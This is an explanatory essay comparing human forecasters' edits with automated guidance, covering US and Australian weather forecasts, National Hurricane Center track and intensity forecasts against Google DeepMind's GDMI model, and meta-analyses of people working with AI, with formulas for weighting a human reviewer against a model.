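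For 2012, Novak and colleagues compared the forecasters' temperature maps with a wider range of guidance. The forecasters' maps were significantly more accurate than every uncorrected model and than gridded model output statistics (MOS). But after automatic bias correction, the European ensemble's average was significantly more accurate than the forecasters' maps for days five to seven. That ensemble run had been available for nine hours when the forecasters issued their final maps, and for those days they would have done better, on average, to issue its corrected version unchanged.

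| Guidance | Forecast | Period | Result for the forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two American models | 1 inch of rain, day 1 | About two decades | 20–40% better |
| European model | 1 inch of rain, day 1 | 2008–2012 | 5–15% better |
| Corrected ensemble | 1 inch of rain, days 1 and 3 | 2012 | No significant difference |
| MOS, later run | Daytime high, days 3, 5 and 7 | 2007–2012 | 4–5% better |
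| Uncorrected models | Daytime high, days 3–7 | 2012 | Better |
| Corrected European ensemble average | Daytime high, days 5–7 | 2012 | Worse |

Compared with the best unreviewed output, the forecasters did not detectably improve the rain forecasts, and they made the later temperature forecasts worse. The first two rows alone would make the forecasters look indispensable.

The comparison in the last row may have favoured the ensemble somewhat, because the center corrected the models towards a gridded analysis of the weather and then used that same analysis as the truth. The forecasters' blends also began with corrected models, but the forecasters then adjusted them at individual points.

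Novak and colleagues concluded that it was premature to call human forecasters superior. They wrote that as models and correction methods improve, "it is difficult to envision the human forecaster adding quality" in terms of accuracy.

### Larger edits and larger gains

The forecasters might have beaten MOS by noticing the days when it was badly wrong, as Forecaster B did in Brooks's thought experiment. To check, Novak and colleagues sorted the 2012 forecasts for days four to seven by how far the forecasters had departed from MOS. Small departures were common and reduced the average error by about 5%, while departures of more than 8°F were rare and reduced it by nearly 15%. They took this as evidence that forecasters could recognise when to depart from MOS.

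But the forecasters had information that MOS lacked. The MOS run in this comparison used data from midday (Universal Time) and came out an hour before the forecasters issued their final forecasts. The latest European model runs available to the forecasters were twelve hours older, but the European model was better, and MOS didn't use it.

A forecaster with no skill at spotting failures could produce the same pattern by copying a better model. Suppose MOS has a typical error of 5 degrees and another forecast has a typical error of 4.5, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a forecaster who always copied the second forecast would have a typical error about 2% smaller than that of MOS on days when the two differed by 2 degrees, and about 22% smaller when they differed by 10. A large disagreement is a sign that at least one forecast is badly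 wrong, and it is more likely to be the one that is less accurate on average.

An improvement of 15% is also modest for such large changes. If MOS missed by 10°F on those occasions, the forecasters moved the forecast by more than 8°F but removed only about 1.5°F of error. Novak and colleagues say that forecasters usually changed the forecast in the right direction, so some edits must have overshot or gone badly wrong. Showing real skill at large edits would require scoring them against the corrected ensemble, and Novak and colleagues call for tests against better guidance.

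### Signs of learning

The forecasters' record against the European model is more encouraging. Its rain forecasts reached the center in the mid-2000s, and between 2008 and 2012 the forecasters' lead over it nearly doubled. Novak and colleagues suggest that the forecasters had learned when to depart from the model. Drawing on their own experience at the center, they credit a greater emphasis on starting from the most skilful guidance and changing it only when confidence was high. They also describe forecasters leaving a model out of the average when it showed a spurious tropical cyclone.

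Five yearly scores make a short trend, though, and there are other possible explanations. The center was also getting more guidance from abroad then, so forecasters could have pulled further ahead of the European model by using other sources, without learning anything about that model's faults. Novak and colleagues describe the key test as whether forecasters can learn to beat the best corrected guidance. They thought that scoring forecasters promptly against that guidance and training them in its strengths and weaknesses would help.

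The paper also acknowledges limits to its results. The comparisons with corrected guidance covered at most two years and only two weather elements. Good automatic correction was not yet available for others, including wind, cloud cover and visibility. The evaluation scored single values rather than probabilities, and it left out the cost of the forecasters' time, which becomes important when a forecaster and an automatic product are equally accurate.

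### Later American comparisons

The National Blend of Models gave forecasters across the country corrected, averaged guidance of the kind that had done well in 2012. *The US National Blend of Models Statistical Post-Processing of Probability of Precipitation* (Hamill, 2017) described the aim as guidance good enough that forecasters would need to do much less manual editing.

Huntemann, Plumb and Ruth (2017) compared the blend's second version with official forecasts by National Weather Service forecasters from July to October 2016. The two had comparable skill on temperature at 1,319 weather stations. The blend looked better when scored against the gridded analysis used to correct it, while the official forecasts scored equally well against the stations and the analysis. The center's 2012 temperature result has the same problem. The second version did not become operational until November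 2016, so many of the official forecasts probably started from other guidance. The comparison can't isolate the effect of editing the blend.

Huntemann and colleagues found that systems that consistently forecast too little wind did well on average error but poorly on the Heidke score, which measures how often a forecast falls in the right category. A forecaster who raised these systems' wind forecasts could make the average error worse while giving better notice of strong winds.

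Sukovich (2014) found that the center's forecasts of the heaviest 1% and 0.1% of rainfall improved gradually from 2001 to 2011. According to NOAA's *Project Accomplishments*, a 2026 follow-up by Stovern and colleagues found further improvement from 2012 to 2024. Because the models also improved, neither trend can show whether the forecasters' contribution grew or shrank.

A 2025 study by James and Schumacher, in the same NOAA collection, does compare the forecasters with a model baseline. It tested the center's daily outlook for excessive rain, which gives probabilities, against probabilities from an ensemble of ten detailed forecasts. The ensemble probability was simply the share of forecasts that predicted more rain than some threshold, so four out of ten gave 40%. With flash flood guidance as the threshold, meaning the amount of rain likely to cause flooding, the ensemble probabilities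 had better Brier skill than the outlook in five of eight regions of the country. With fixed amounts as the threshold, they also did better in another two regions, which left the forecasters ahead only in the southeast.

James and Schumacher give a margin of 25–30%, but that is for an ensemble run that starts three hours after the outlook's nominal time, with the best-performing threshold selected for each region. The midnight run is a fairer comparison, and it also outperformed the outlook in five regions with flash flood guidance. The results depended considerably on which rainfall events counted as excessive. Even so, this is a poor result for the outlook, because the forecasters could have calculated the same fractions themselves.

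For temperature, the Weather Prediction Center still publishes its forecasters' scores against Model Output Statistics (MOS), a weaker baseline than the National Blend of Models. Its *WPC Verification* page, last modified in April 2025, lists charts of the forecasters' improvement over MOS up to March 2025, including one restricted to the stations they adjusted. The newest charts comparing the forecasters with the National Blend are from December 2019. According to *An Update on Recent Development with the National Blend of Models* (Levine, Rudack and colleagues, 2024), by January 2024 the National Weather Service was routinely using the blend for day three and beyond. Improvement over MOS is therefore little evidence that the center's remaining edits improve the forecast that the public would otherwise get.

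### Harmful and helpful edits in Australia

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology has examined its forecasters' edits more directly. *Streamlining the graphical forecast process* (Just and Foley, 2020) describes an automatic first draft that the Bureau made from a corrected average of models. Many forecasters distrusted the draft because they thought averaging blurred the weather and weakened extremes, and they feared the forecast would flip back and forth as new model runs arrived. When the Bureau began systematic scoring, it found the drafts "by and large of comparable quality" to the official forecasts, and in many cases forecasts based on the average were more stable. In 2018 and 2019 the Bureau made the draft standard for days three to seven. Forecasters were to change it only where it had known faults and the weather would have a serious impact, and to record their reasons.

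Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) report in *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* that forecasters in the Northern Territory made automatic temperature forecasts less accurate by editing them throughout the 2016 dry season. The forecasters didn't know this because they had no access to the scores. After seeing the results, they mostly left the automatic temperatures alone, and in later seasons the short-range forecasts gained more than a day of skill. A one-day gain means, for example, that a three-day forecast becomes as accurate as a two-day forecast used to be.

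Forecasters around the country still believed they improved the guidance in extreme heat. To test this, the Bureau used a weighted squared error that emphasises temperatures in the hottest 3% for each station but still penalises false alarms. Scoring only the days that turned out very hot would have favoured anyone who always forecast too much heat. On ordinary squared error, the official forecasts for the summer of 2019–20, known as Black Summer for its fires, were no better than the automatic ones, but on the weighted score they were significantly better for the first three days, by about one day of skill at short range.

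Their other successes came from knowing about a specific fault. In southwestern Western Australia, automatic wind forecasts were too low because the data used to correct them included readings from instruments at non-standard heights. Forecasters who knew this systematically raised the forecast wind speeds, which added one to two days of skill at short range in the winter of 2023. Weather models have taken about a decade to gain one day of skill.

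Forecasters also made large improvements to wind forecasts for high mountain peaks. Bureau staff interviewed them about their methods and tested an automated version of those methods on past forecasts. This version was more accurate than the existing guidance, and on days five to seven it also beat the official forecasts that people had edited. The Bureau then added the techniques to the automatic system, so forecasters no longer needed to apply them by hand.

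Loveday and colleagues also found that in one case forecasters and software were predicting different things. For years the Bureau had not precisely defined its hourly wind forecast. The software predicted the wind on the hour, while forecasters predicted something closer to the peak within the hour, which was more useful for warnings. Scoring both against the same measure would have made one look worse than it was. The Bureau now produces both forecasts, using a simple equation to estimate the peak from the wind on the hour. In a test on past data, that equation beat the official forecasts of peak wind at every forecast range.

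The baseline for American forecasters is also improving. The Meteorological Development Laboratory's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026) announced a further upgrade for autumn 2026 to reduce errors during seasonal transitions, such as forecasts that are too hot in the first heat wave of the year. If the upgrade works, forecasters who correct those errors by hand will have less to add. The blend still depends partly on human forecasts. Manikin and Rudack show that because version 5.0 now takes in data from the National Hurricane Center, it predicted much stronger winds for Hurricane Melissa than the previous version, whose top speed 33 hours ahead was below 40 knots.

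## Hurricane forecasts since Google DeepMind's model arrived

Cangialosi and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025, the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts in the Atlantic were about as skillful as the three best automatic consensus products. In 2025 a new AI model from Google DeepMind predicted Atlantic tracks better than both the official forecasts and the consensus products for the first three days. Forecasters could see its output before issuing their own forecasts, so the record since then is a fairly direct test of whether experts improve on a model that is better than any they had before.

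### A new forecast every six hours

The National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast for each active storm every six hours. It gives the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind at eight points between 12 and 120 hours ahead. The forecaster has about three hours to prepare it, starting with an estimate of the storm's current position, direction and strength. Even estimating the current strength takes judgement. For Iselle in August 2026, satellite estimates of the maximum wind ranged from 50 to 67 knots, and the forecaster kept the official estimate at 60.

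The forecaster then compares the newest tracks from a dozen or so models and consensus products with one another and with the previous official forecast. In July 2026, for example, the guidance for a tropical depression near the Gulf coast shifted slightly north. The National Hurricane Center moved its own track the same way by blending TVCN, a simple average of several models, with Google DeepMind's forecast. Michael Brennan, the center's director, defends this approach in Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), arguing that every storm poses different problems.

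Google DeepMind's model starts from the European Centre's estimate of the current atmosphere, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). It then forecasts from patterns in weather records going back to 1940 and in a worldwide archive of past storms. The archive matters because weather records on a coarse grid make hurricanes look too weak. The European Centre's own AI model relied on such records, and in 2025 it predicted tracks well but had practically no skill with wind strength. Google DeepMind's model produced up to 50 forecasts at a time that year. The center labels their average, the ensemble mean, GDMI.

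The center worked with Google DeepMind to develop the model and used it experimentally in 2025. The center's science officer at the time said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) that staff tested the new AI models first, and forecasters began using them as guidance during the season as they gained experience. The first big test was Hurricane Erin in August. The model's forecast (GDMI) had the lowest track and intensity errors of any forecast for the first three days, according to data compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, and reported in Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025). Google updated the model's storm tracker in September, while forecasters were still learning to use the model.

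### Track forecasts in 2025

The center's 2025 tables compare official forecasts with model versions that were ready in time for forecasters to use. HCCA, the corrected consensus, was the best of the older products in the Atlantic. The figures are average errors in nautical miles.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | GDMI | HCCA | Eastern Pacific: official | GDMI | HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
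| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 |

In the Atlantic, GDMI's average error was 15–18% smaller than that of the official forecasts from 24 to 72 hours ahead. That is more than the "slight" lead that Cangialosi and colleagues describe from 12 to 72 hours. The lead looks smaller in terms of skill, which measures how much of the CLIPER5 baseline's error a forecast removes. At 48 hours, the official forecasts scored 74% and GDMI scored 78%, but because so little error remained, those four points meant that GDMI's average error was 16% smaller. By day four the lead had almost disappeared, and on day five the official forecasts were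 a little better than GDMI.

In the eastern Pacific, the pattern was reversed. GDMI and the forecasters were about level up to 36 hours, but GDMI's average miss was 6% smaller at 48 hours and 27% smaller at 96. Its four-day forecasts were nearly as accurate as the official three-day forecasts. The forecasters' own track forecasts for the basin set accuracy records at every lead time from 24 to 120 hours, so a bad year does not explain the gap.

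In the Atlantic, the forecasters also beat all three of the main older consensus products at every lead time except day five, when HCCA was better. Judged against those products alone, they would seem to have added modest value, but their departures from GDMI, the best available model, raised the average miss at 48 hours from 41.4 miles to 49.2.

Some of the forecasters' lead over the consensus products may be due to GDMI. They had no such lead across the 2023 to 2025 seasons combined, and in 2025 they could move their forecasts towards a better model. The tables can't separate the model's effect from an improvement in the forecasters' own judgement.

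### Wind strength and rapid intensification

Forecasters predicted wind strength about as accurately as GDMI. In the Atlantic, their average error was 1.0 knot smaller than GDMI's at 12 hours and 1.5 knots smaller at 120. GDMI's error was smaller at 36, 48 and 60 hours, by at most 0.8 knots, and the two were within 0.1 knot of each other at the other three lead times. The center's table shows GDMI ahead at only three of the eight lead times, although Local 10 reported that it beat the official intensity forecast at most of them.

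In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were more accurate than GDMI at every lead time, by 0.7 to 2.7 knots. But HCCA was more accurate than the forecasters at 12 and 24 hours, and another corrected consensus was more accurate at 48 and 96. Compared with the best automatic guidance in each ocean, forecasters added little or nothing to the average accuracy of intensity forecasts, but they didn't clearly reduce it.

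Average errors may hide the cases that matter most. Rapid intensification is a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum wind in 24 hours, and people who planned to ride out the storm can find that they should have fled. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, which accounted for about 10% of all forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues score forecasts of these episodes with the critical success index, which uses the same formula as the threat score for rain.

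In both oceans, the official forecasts for storms that intensified rapidly from 2023 to 2025 detected more episodes of rapid intensification than any of the guidance in the comparison and had a higher critical success index. This is the best evidence that hurricane forecasters add something in dangerous cases, but GDMI existed for only part of the 2025 season, and the scores leave out false alarms in storms that never intensified rapidly.

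When rapid intensification was under way or forecast, the official forecasts had smaller average errors than the models at nearly every lead time in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific, they were among the best only up to 36 hours ahead. Some consensus products and regional hurricane models did better at longer lead times, though there were few cases. Local 10 reported that in 2025 GDMI's ensemble gave the best probabilities of rapid intensification two to three days ahead but performed poorly at shorter range.

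The center's best example of a successful forecast is Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots. The storm strengthened by 105 knots in 72 hours. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a 40-knot tropical storm, forecasters predicted a 125-knot hurricane over western Jamaica. They gave almost three days' notice that it would make landfall at Category 5, the highest class. According to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, the official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than all the model guidance at lead times up to 96 hours.

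The forecasters improved on the best model's wind forecasts for Melissa, but not on its track forecasts. Weak steering winds led the models to predict widely different tracks, and the main American model, the GFS, wrongly predicted that the storm would turn away before reaching Jamaica. The official track forecasts beat nearly all the models, which suggests that the forecasters were right to discount the GFS. But GDMI's track forecasts were as good as the official ones or slightly better, and Hogsett credits AI models with indicating Melissa's likely path and strength very early.

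### The 2026 season

GDMI led on track again in 2026. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026) reported that by 6 September GDMI's track error at five days was as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's, based on Franklin's figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. GDMI only matched the forecasters on intensity, where HCCA did best. In mid-October, Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reported that GDMI was still ahead of the official track forecast in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Franklin's figures are preliminary, and the center's final figures for 2026 may not appear until next spring, since its report on the 2025 season was dated 30 March 2026.

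Most of the 2026 evidence comes from the Pacific. The Atlantic had ten named storms and one hurricane, Isaias (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, ten of which became hurricanes (Commander, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, 2026).

Traditional models at first predicted that Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while GDMI predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start. More than three days ahead, GDMI's predicted landfall time was within a few hours of the actual one. The storm came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Brennan told Meszaros that GDMI had the best forecast of the storm's path, but that the center's forecast of its strength was better.

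Google DeepMind released the model openly in August 2026 (Google DeepMind, *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones*, 2026). Other forecasters can therefore run it themselves, and the public may increasingly see its forecast track beside the official one.

### Accuracy, steadiness and Hurricane Lowell

Part of the forecasters' shortfall in track accuracy may be deliberate. A model's predicted track can shift sharply from one run to the next and then shift back. Forecasters prefer to move the official track gradually until they are confident that a change is real. Local 10 reports that the center knows this makes its forecasts somewhat less accurate, though it aims to be both the most accurate and the steadiest.

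People who act on forecasts have good reasons to want them to be steady. The center issues hurricane watches about 48 hours before it expects damaging winds to arrive and warnings about 36 hours before. Suppose one forecast puts a county inside the danger zone, the next puts it outside and the third puts it back. An official who follows each one might order an evacuation, cancel it and then order it again with twelve hours lost. A steadier forecast could lead to better decisions even if its average error were slightly larger, in which case it would have higher value in Murphy's terms despite its lower quality.

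Changing the official track gradually can make a forecast more or less accurate. Suppose a forecaster always moves the official track halfway to the model's new one. If the model's runs scatter at random around the right answer with a typical error of 40 miles, and each run's error is unrelated to the last, the official track's typical error settles at about 23 miles, so smoothing helps. But if the model is right and its track moves 30 miles east with every run, the official track ends up 30 miles too far west. Real model errors usually persist from one run to the next, so smoothing helps less than in this example, and the forecaster can't tell at the time whether a shift is noise or a trend.

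With the older models, forecasters seem to have lost little accuracy by keeping the track steady from one forecast to the next. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts four and five days ahead were more accurate and steadier than the GFS, the European and British models and HCCA. TVCA, the Atlantic version of the simple consensus, was about as accurate but less steady. Cangialosi and colleagues did not include GDMI in that comparison.

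Forecasters faced this choice with Hurricane Lowell, which approached Hawaii in early September 2026. About three days before the storm's closest approach, most models had its centre passing 100–200 nautical miles west of Kauai County, the state's westernmost. The National Hurricane Center noted that HCCA and GDMI had both been doing well on this storm. Their tracks lay on the eastern side of the range, and the forecaster gave the official track "a slight eastward nudge", according to the full discussion reprinted by Big Island Video News.

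The next day those two were still on the eastern edge, and the National Hurricane Center moved its track east again. Guidance for a later forecast had shifted further east, and the center followed, raising the wind risk for Kauai and Niihau. On 7 September the guidance was about 30 miles east of the last official track, and the center moved its forecast once more and issued a tropical storm watch for Oahu. Lowell later sideswiped Kauai and Niihau.

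Repeated small moves in one direction can suggest that a forecaster is reacting too slowly. If each forecast made full use of the available information, the next revision would be as likely to go west as east. The first two adjustments to Lowell's track look like slow reactions, since the forecasters already knew that two of their better models predicted a track further east and moved the forecast only part of the way there. The later adjustments are harder to judge because the models' predicted tracks were also shifting.

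Through 8 September, GDMI had a much smaller average track error on Lowell than any other forecast, including the official one. That average counts every forecast position equally, including those over open ocean. Franklin instead looked at successive forecasts of where Lowell would be when it came closest to Hawaii, which mattered most to people there. GDMI's had jumped about erratically at first, and Franklin thought that the official forecast had converged on the track faster and had been more consistent about timing.

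If users want a steady forecast, software could provide one without a forecaster, by averaging GDMI's last two runs or by moving its track only part of the way towards each new one. A fair test of the forecasters' steadiness would therefore compare the official forecast with a smoothed version of GDMI, on both errors and jumps. If the official forecast did better on either, that would show that forecasters can tell real shifts from false ones.

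### Limits of the comparison

Because forecasters saw GDMI before issuing their forecasts, the official record does not show how well they would do without it. The forecaster for Iselle described the official track as "very close" to HCCA and GDMI. A forecaster who copied GDMI exactly would tie with it every time and appear equally skilled. Forecasters working without GDMI would probably have lost to it by more. The record can still be used to measure added value, which depends on whether a person with access to the model improves the forecast.

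The 2025 comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because GDMI was not yet available. The comparison is still paired, but it may not represent the whole season. In the eastern Pacific, it covers 49 of the 67 official five-day forecasts. The average official error on the 18 missing forecasts works out to about 68 miles, well below the 112 miles for the 49 included. These figures don't show whether GDMI would have kept its lead on the easier cases.

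A bigger problem is that the samples contain few independent forecasts. The center issues four forecasts a day for each storm, and successive forecasts often share the same error. The 135 Atlantic forecasts at 48 hours cover only about 34 storm-days from at most 11 storms, and the 59 at five days cover about 15 storm-days. A few long-lived storms could therefore explain why GDMI's lead disappeared at long range in the Atlantic but appeared only at long range in the Pacific.

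The 2025 gap between GDMI and the official forecast also somewhat exaggerates what forecasters lost by not following GDMI, because GDMI was chosen as the baseline after the results were known. The center compared the official Atlantic track with 12 other models and products that year, not counting CLIPER5. Even if all of them were equally good, one would have come first by luck, and the forecasters would have looked worse beside it. They could not have known in June 2025 that GDMI would come first.

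The 2026 season is a fairer test because everyone knew in advance which model to watch. GDMI led again, mostly on different storms in a different ocean, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Hogsett had urged the public to focus on the official forecast because verification over many storms showed it was more skilful than any individual model. The official forecast did outperform the older models, but it no longer outperforms GDMI at predicting a storm's track.

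### How a forecaster can lose to a model they can see

A forecaster who can see GDMI could copy it and never do worse. Averaging it with weaker guidance can make the forecast better or worse, depending on how similar their errors are. If two forecasts have typical errors a and b, and their errors have correlation r, an equal blend of them has a mean squared error of

(a² + b² + 2rab) / 4

In the Atlantic, the average error at 48 hours was 52.5 miles for HCCA and 41.4 for GDMI. If errors of this size are typical, the equal blend beats GDMI only when r, the correlation between the two models' errors, is below about 0.55. Models that start from much the same observations often make similar errors, so r could well be higher. With an r of 0.7, the blend would miss by 43.3 miles, about two miles more than GDMI alone. The best possible blend at that correlation would give HCCA a weight of about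 14% and reduce GDMI's error by only 0.3 miles.

An equal blend would therefore explain only about a quarter of the official forecast's 7.8-mile deficit. On the same assumptions, a forecaster who only blended these two would match the official figure of 49.2 miles by giving GDMI a weight of about 15%. Real forecasters use more guidance than this, so the 15% is only a rough indication. But a low weight would have been sensible at the start of 2025, when the model was experimental and had no operational record, so forecasters had to learn partly during the season how accurate it was.

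By 2026 this excuse was less convincing. In their public discussions of Lowell, forecasters called GDMI and HCCA "typically better-performing" but placed the official track west of both. According to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026), the official track for Isaias was also west of both on the morning of 7 October, even after forecasters had moved it east. Forecasters' preference for keeping the track steady probably explains some of this, and experts' general tendency to give a machine's advice too little weight may also contribute.

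Caution could be another reason. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that meteorologists are uncomfortable not knowing why the model gets the right answer. They also can't easily tell when it is about to fail. A forecaster who stays between GDMI and the other models gives up some accuracy on most days in exchange for a smaller miss if GDMI goes badly wrong. That could be worthwhile for a city with a million people to evacuate. The case for it would be stronger if the official forecasts had fewer very large misses than GDMI, but the center's comparison gives only averages.

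Blending loses much less accuracy when the forecasts are closer in quality, which helps to explain why forecasters did better on wind strength. At 48 hours in the Atlantic, GDMI's average intensity error was 12.3 knots, compared with 14.2 for the best consensus product. If their errors have the same correlation of 0.7, an equal blend would have a typical error of 12.2 knots, about the same as GDMI. Forecasters could therefore give half the weight to older guidance on intensity without losing accuracy, but GDMI's track forecasts had become too much better than the rest for that to work.

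## Pooled experiments on people working with AI

Hurricane forecasters lost accuracy by departing from a model they could see, but nobody can rerun a season to find out whether others would have done the same. Laboratory experiments can come closer to such a test by comparing how people do a task alone, how an AI system does it alone, and how people do it with the AI's help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to what a reviewer does.

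The experiments used different scores, such as accuracy or quality ratings, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to a common measure, Hedges' g. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely participants' scores vary), adjusted slightly for small samples. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the first group's average was 2.3 points lower than the second's. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

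Many experiments tested several conditions, which gave 370 effect sizes. For each one, the baseline was the average score of people alone or of the AI alone, whichever was higher. People working with AI scored below that baseline on average (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), but much better than people alone (g = 0.64). An experiment that compared them only with people working alone would therefore usually have looked like a success.

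An operator who has already decided to use a model needs a third comparison, between people with AI and the AI alone. The average g for this comparison was 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, so it is unclear whether people on average improved on the AI's unreviewed output. The average also combines two very different groups of results.

### Who was better alone

A person and an AI working together did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The AI was better in 249 of the 370 comparisons, which is why the overall average is negative.

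Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A hotel review is either genuine or fake, so a participant who overrides the AI either corrects an error or creates one. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. The participants were four percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. This would happen if, for example, they overrode it on 20 of every 100 reviews and were right on 8 of those.

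Participants could have gained a good deal from working with the AI. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. Participants working with the AI got most of the way to 95% on the birds, but on the hotel reviews they were less accurate than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. The weighting arithmetic below shows how a simpler habit could produce the same split.

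### Older AI and newer AI

Most of these experiments predate the wide use of language models. Some used no AI, and researchers made up the supposed AI's answers. The loss was concentrated in experiments with simple statistical models (g = −0.59), while those with deep learning showed almost none (−0.02). The effect also rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to a slight gain of 0.11 in those from 2023.

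Human-AI pairs scored below the AI alone in the 2020 papers (−0.21) and well above it in those from 2022 (0.82), but their lead over unaided people hardly changed (0.64 and 0.58). It looks as though the later experiments used AI that was weaker relative to the participants, so the change may not mean that people were learning to use AI.

The pooled results have other limits. They varied greatly between experiments, and researchers chose the tasks and often recruited paid online workers. Using whichever of the human or the AI scored better as the baseline, after seeing the scores, also sets it slightly too high, as it did when Google DeepMind's model was used as the baseline for the 2025 hurricane season. An average score can also hide rare, serious errors that a person might catch.

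On the few tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, pairs did slightly better than the better party alone (0.19), although the interval included zero. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro argued that generative AI suits collaboration because people can draft and revise with it repeatedly.

Vaccaro and the same two colleagues repeated the test on a much larger literature in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find, read and extract results from 420 peer-reviewed papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The loss did not disappear with better AI, though its size is uncertain because it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

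Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allow that second comparison, because most of the experiments have no score for the AI alone. The checks on the AI agents' work were also small, using 30 sampled papers at each stage. A second AI agent found no wrong numbers in the results from its 30 papers, but could not tell how many eligible papers the search had missed.

Pairs did relatively better in both analyses when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the 2024 analysis included only four such results. In one of those experiments, the AI classified an image when its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and passed the other images to people. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another, people edited AI summaries and raised their quality from 4.7 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, but summaries that people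 wrote themselves scored 5.8.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because participants had little chance to learn. They reviewed all 74 papers and found that a typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 trials and never told participants the right answers. Only ten papers included outcome feedback. Results averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither figure is clearly different from zero.

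The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers. In those experiments, g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help only people who can find out how often the AI is right. That would fit with an earlier paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), which found that explanations added almost nothing to plain AI advice. However, no experiment in the set directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the papers could be responsible. Forecasters get feedback every day, but Google DeepMind's model still predicted hurricane tracks more accurately than they did.

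### Why a weaker reviewer can still help

A person who is less accurate than a model can still improve its output if the two make different mistakes. Bates and Granger worked out the best way to average two forecasts in 1969. Suppose that neither the model nor the person errs in one direction on average, that their typical errors are m and p, and that their errors have correlation r. The weight on the person's judgement that gives the smallest squared error is

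w = (m² − rmp) / (m² + p² − 2rmp)

and the model gets the rest. (For a reviewer who replaces the model's number with their own, w is the same ratio, E[ed]/E[d²], that shows whether edits help.) The person's weight is positive only when r is less than m/p. If the model's typical error is 3 and the person's is 4, their errors must correlate below 0.75.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the person | Squared error, best average | Squared error, plain average |
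|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 5.76 | 6.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 7.11 | 7.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 8.31 | 9.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.07 | 8.96 | 10.45 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 9.00 | 11.05 |

The model alone has a squared error of 9. At a correlation of 0.5, a person who gets about a quarter of the weight reduces that to 8.31, but one who gets half of it makes the result worse than the model. At 0.8 the person should get no weight at all. (The formula actually gives −0.10, which would mean moving the answer slightly away from the person's view.)

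As the model improves, the person's errors must be less correlated with the model's for the person's judgment to deserve any weight. If the model's typical error falls to 2 while the person's stays at 4, the correlation must be below 0.5. In practice, an operator has to estimate the size and correlation of the errors from past cases, and *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) warns that weights based on such estimates don't guarantee a smaller error on new cases.

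People and models seem to make fairly different mistakes. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) paired an image classifier with either a person or a second, more accurate classifier, and counted a pair as correct if either partner was right. The pairs that included a person scored higher. These scores are an upper bound, because they assume someone always knows which partner to believe. But *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) describes a practical method that also improved on image classifiers by adding labels from less accurate people.

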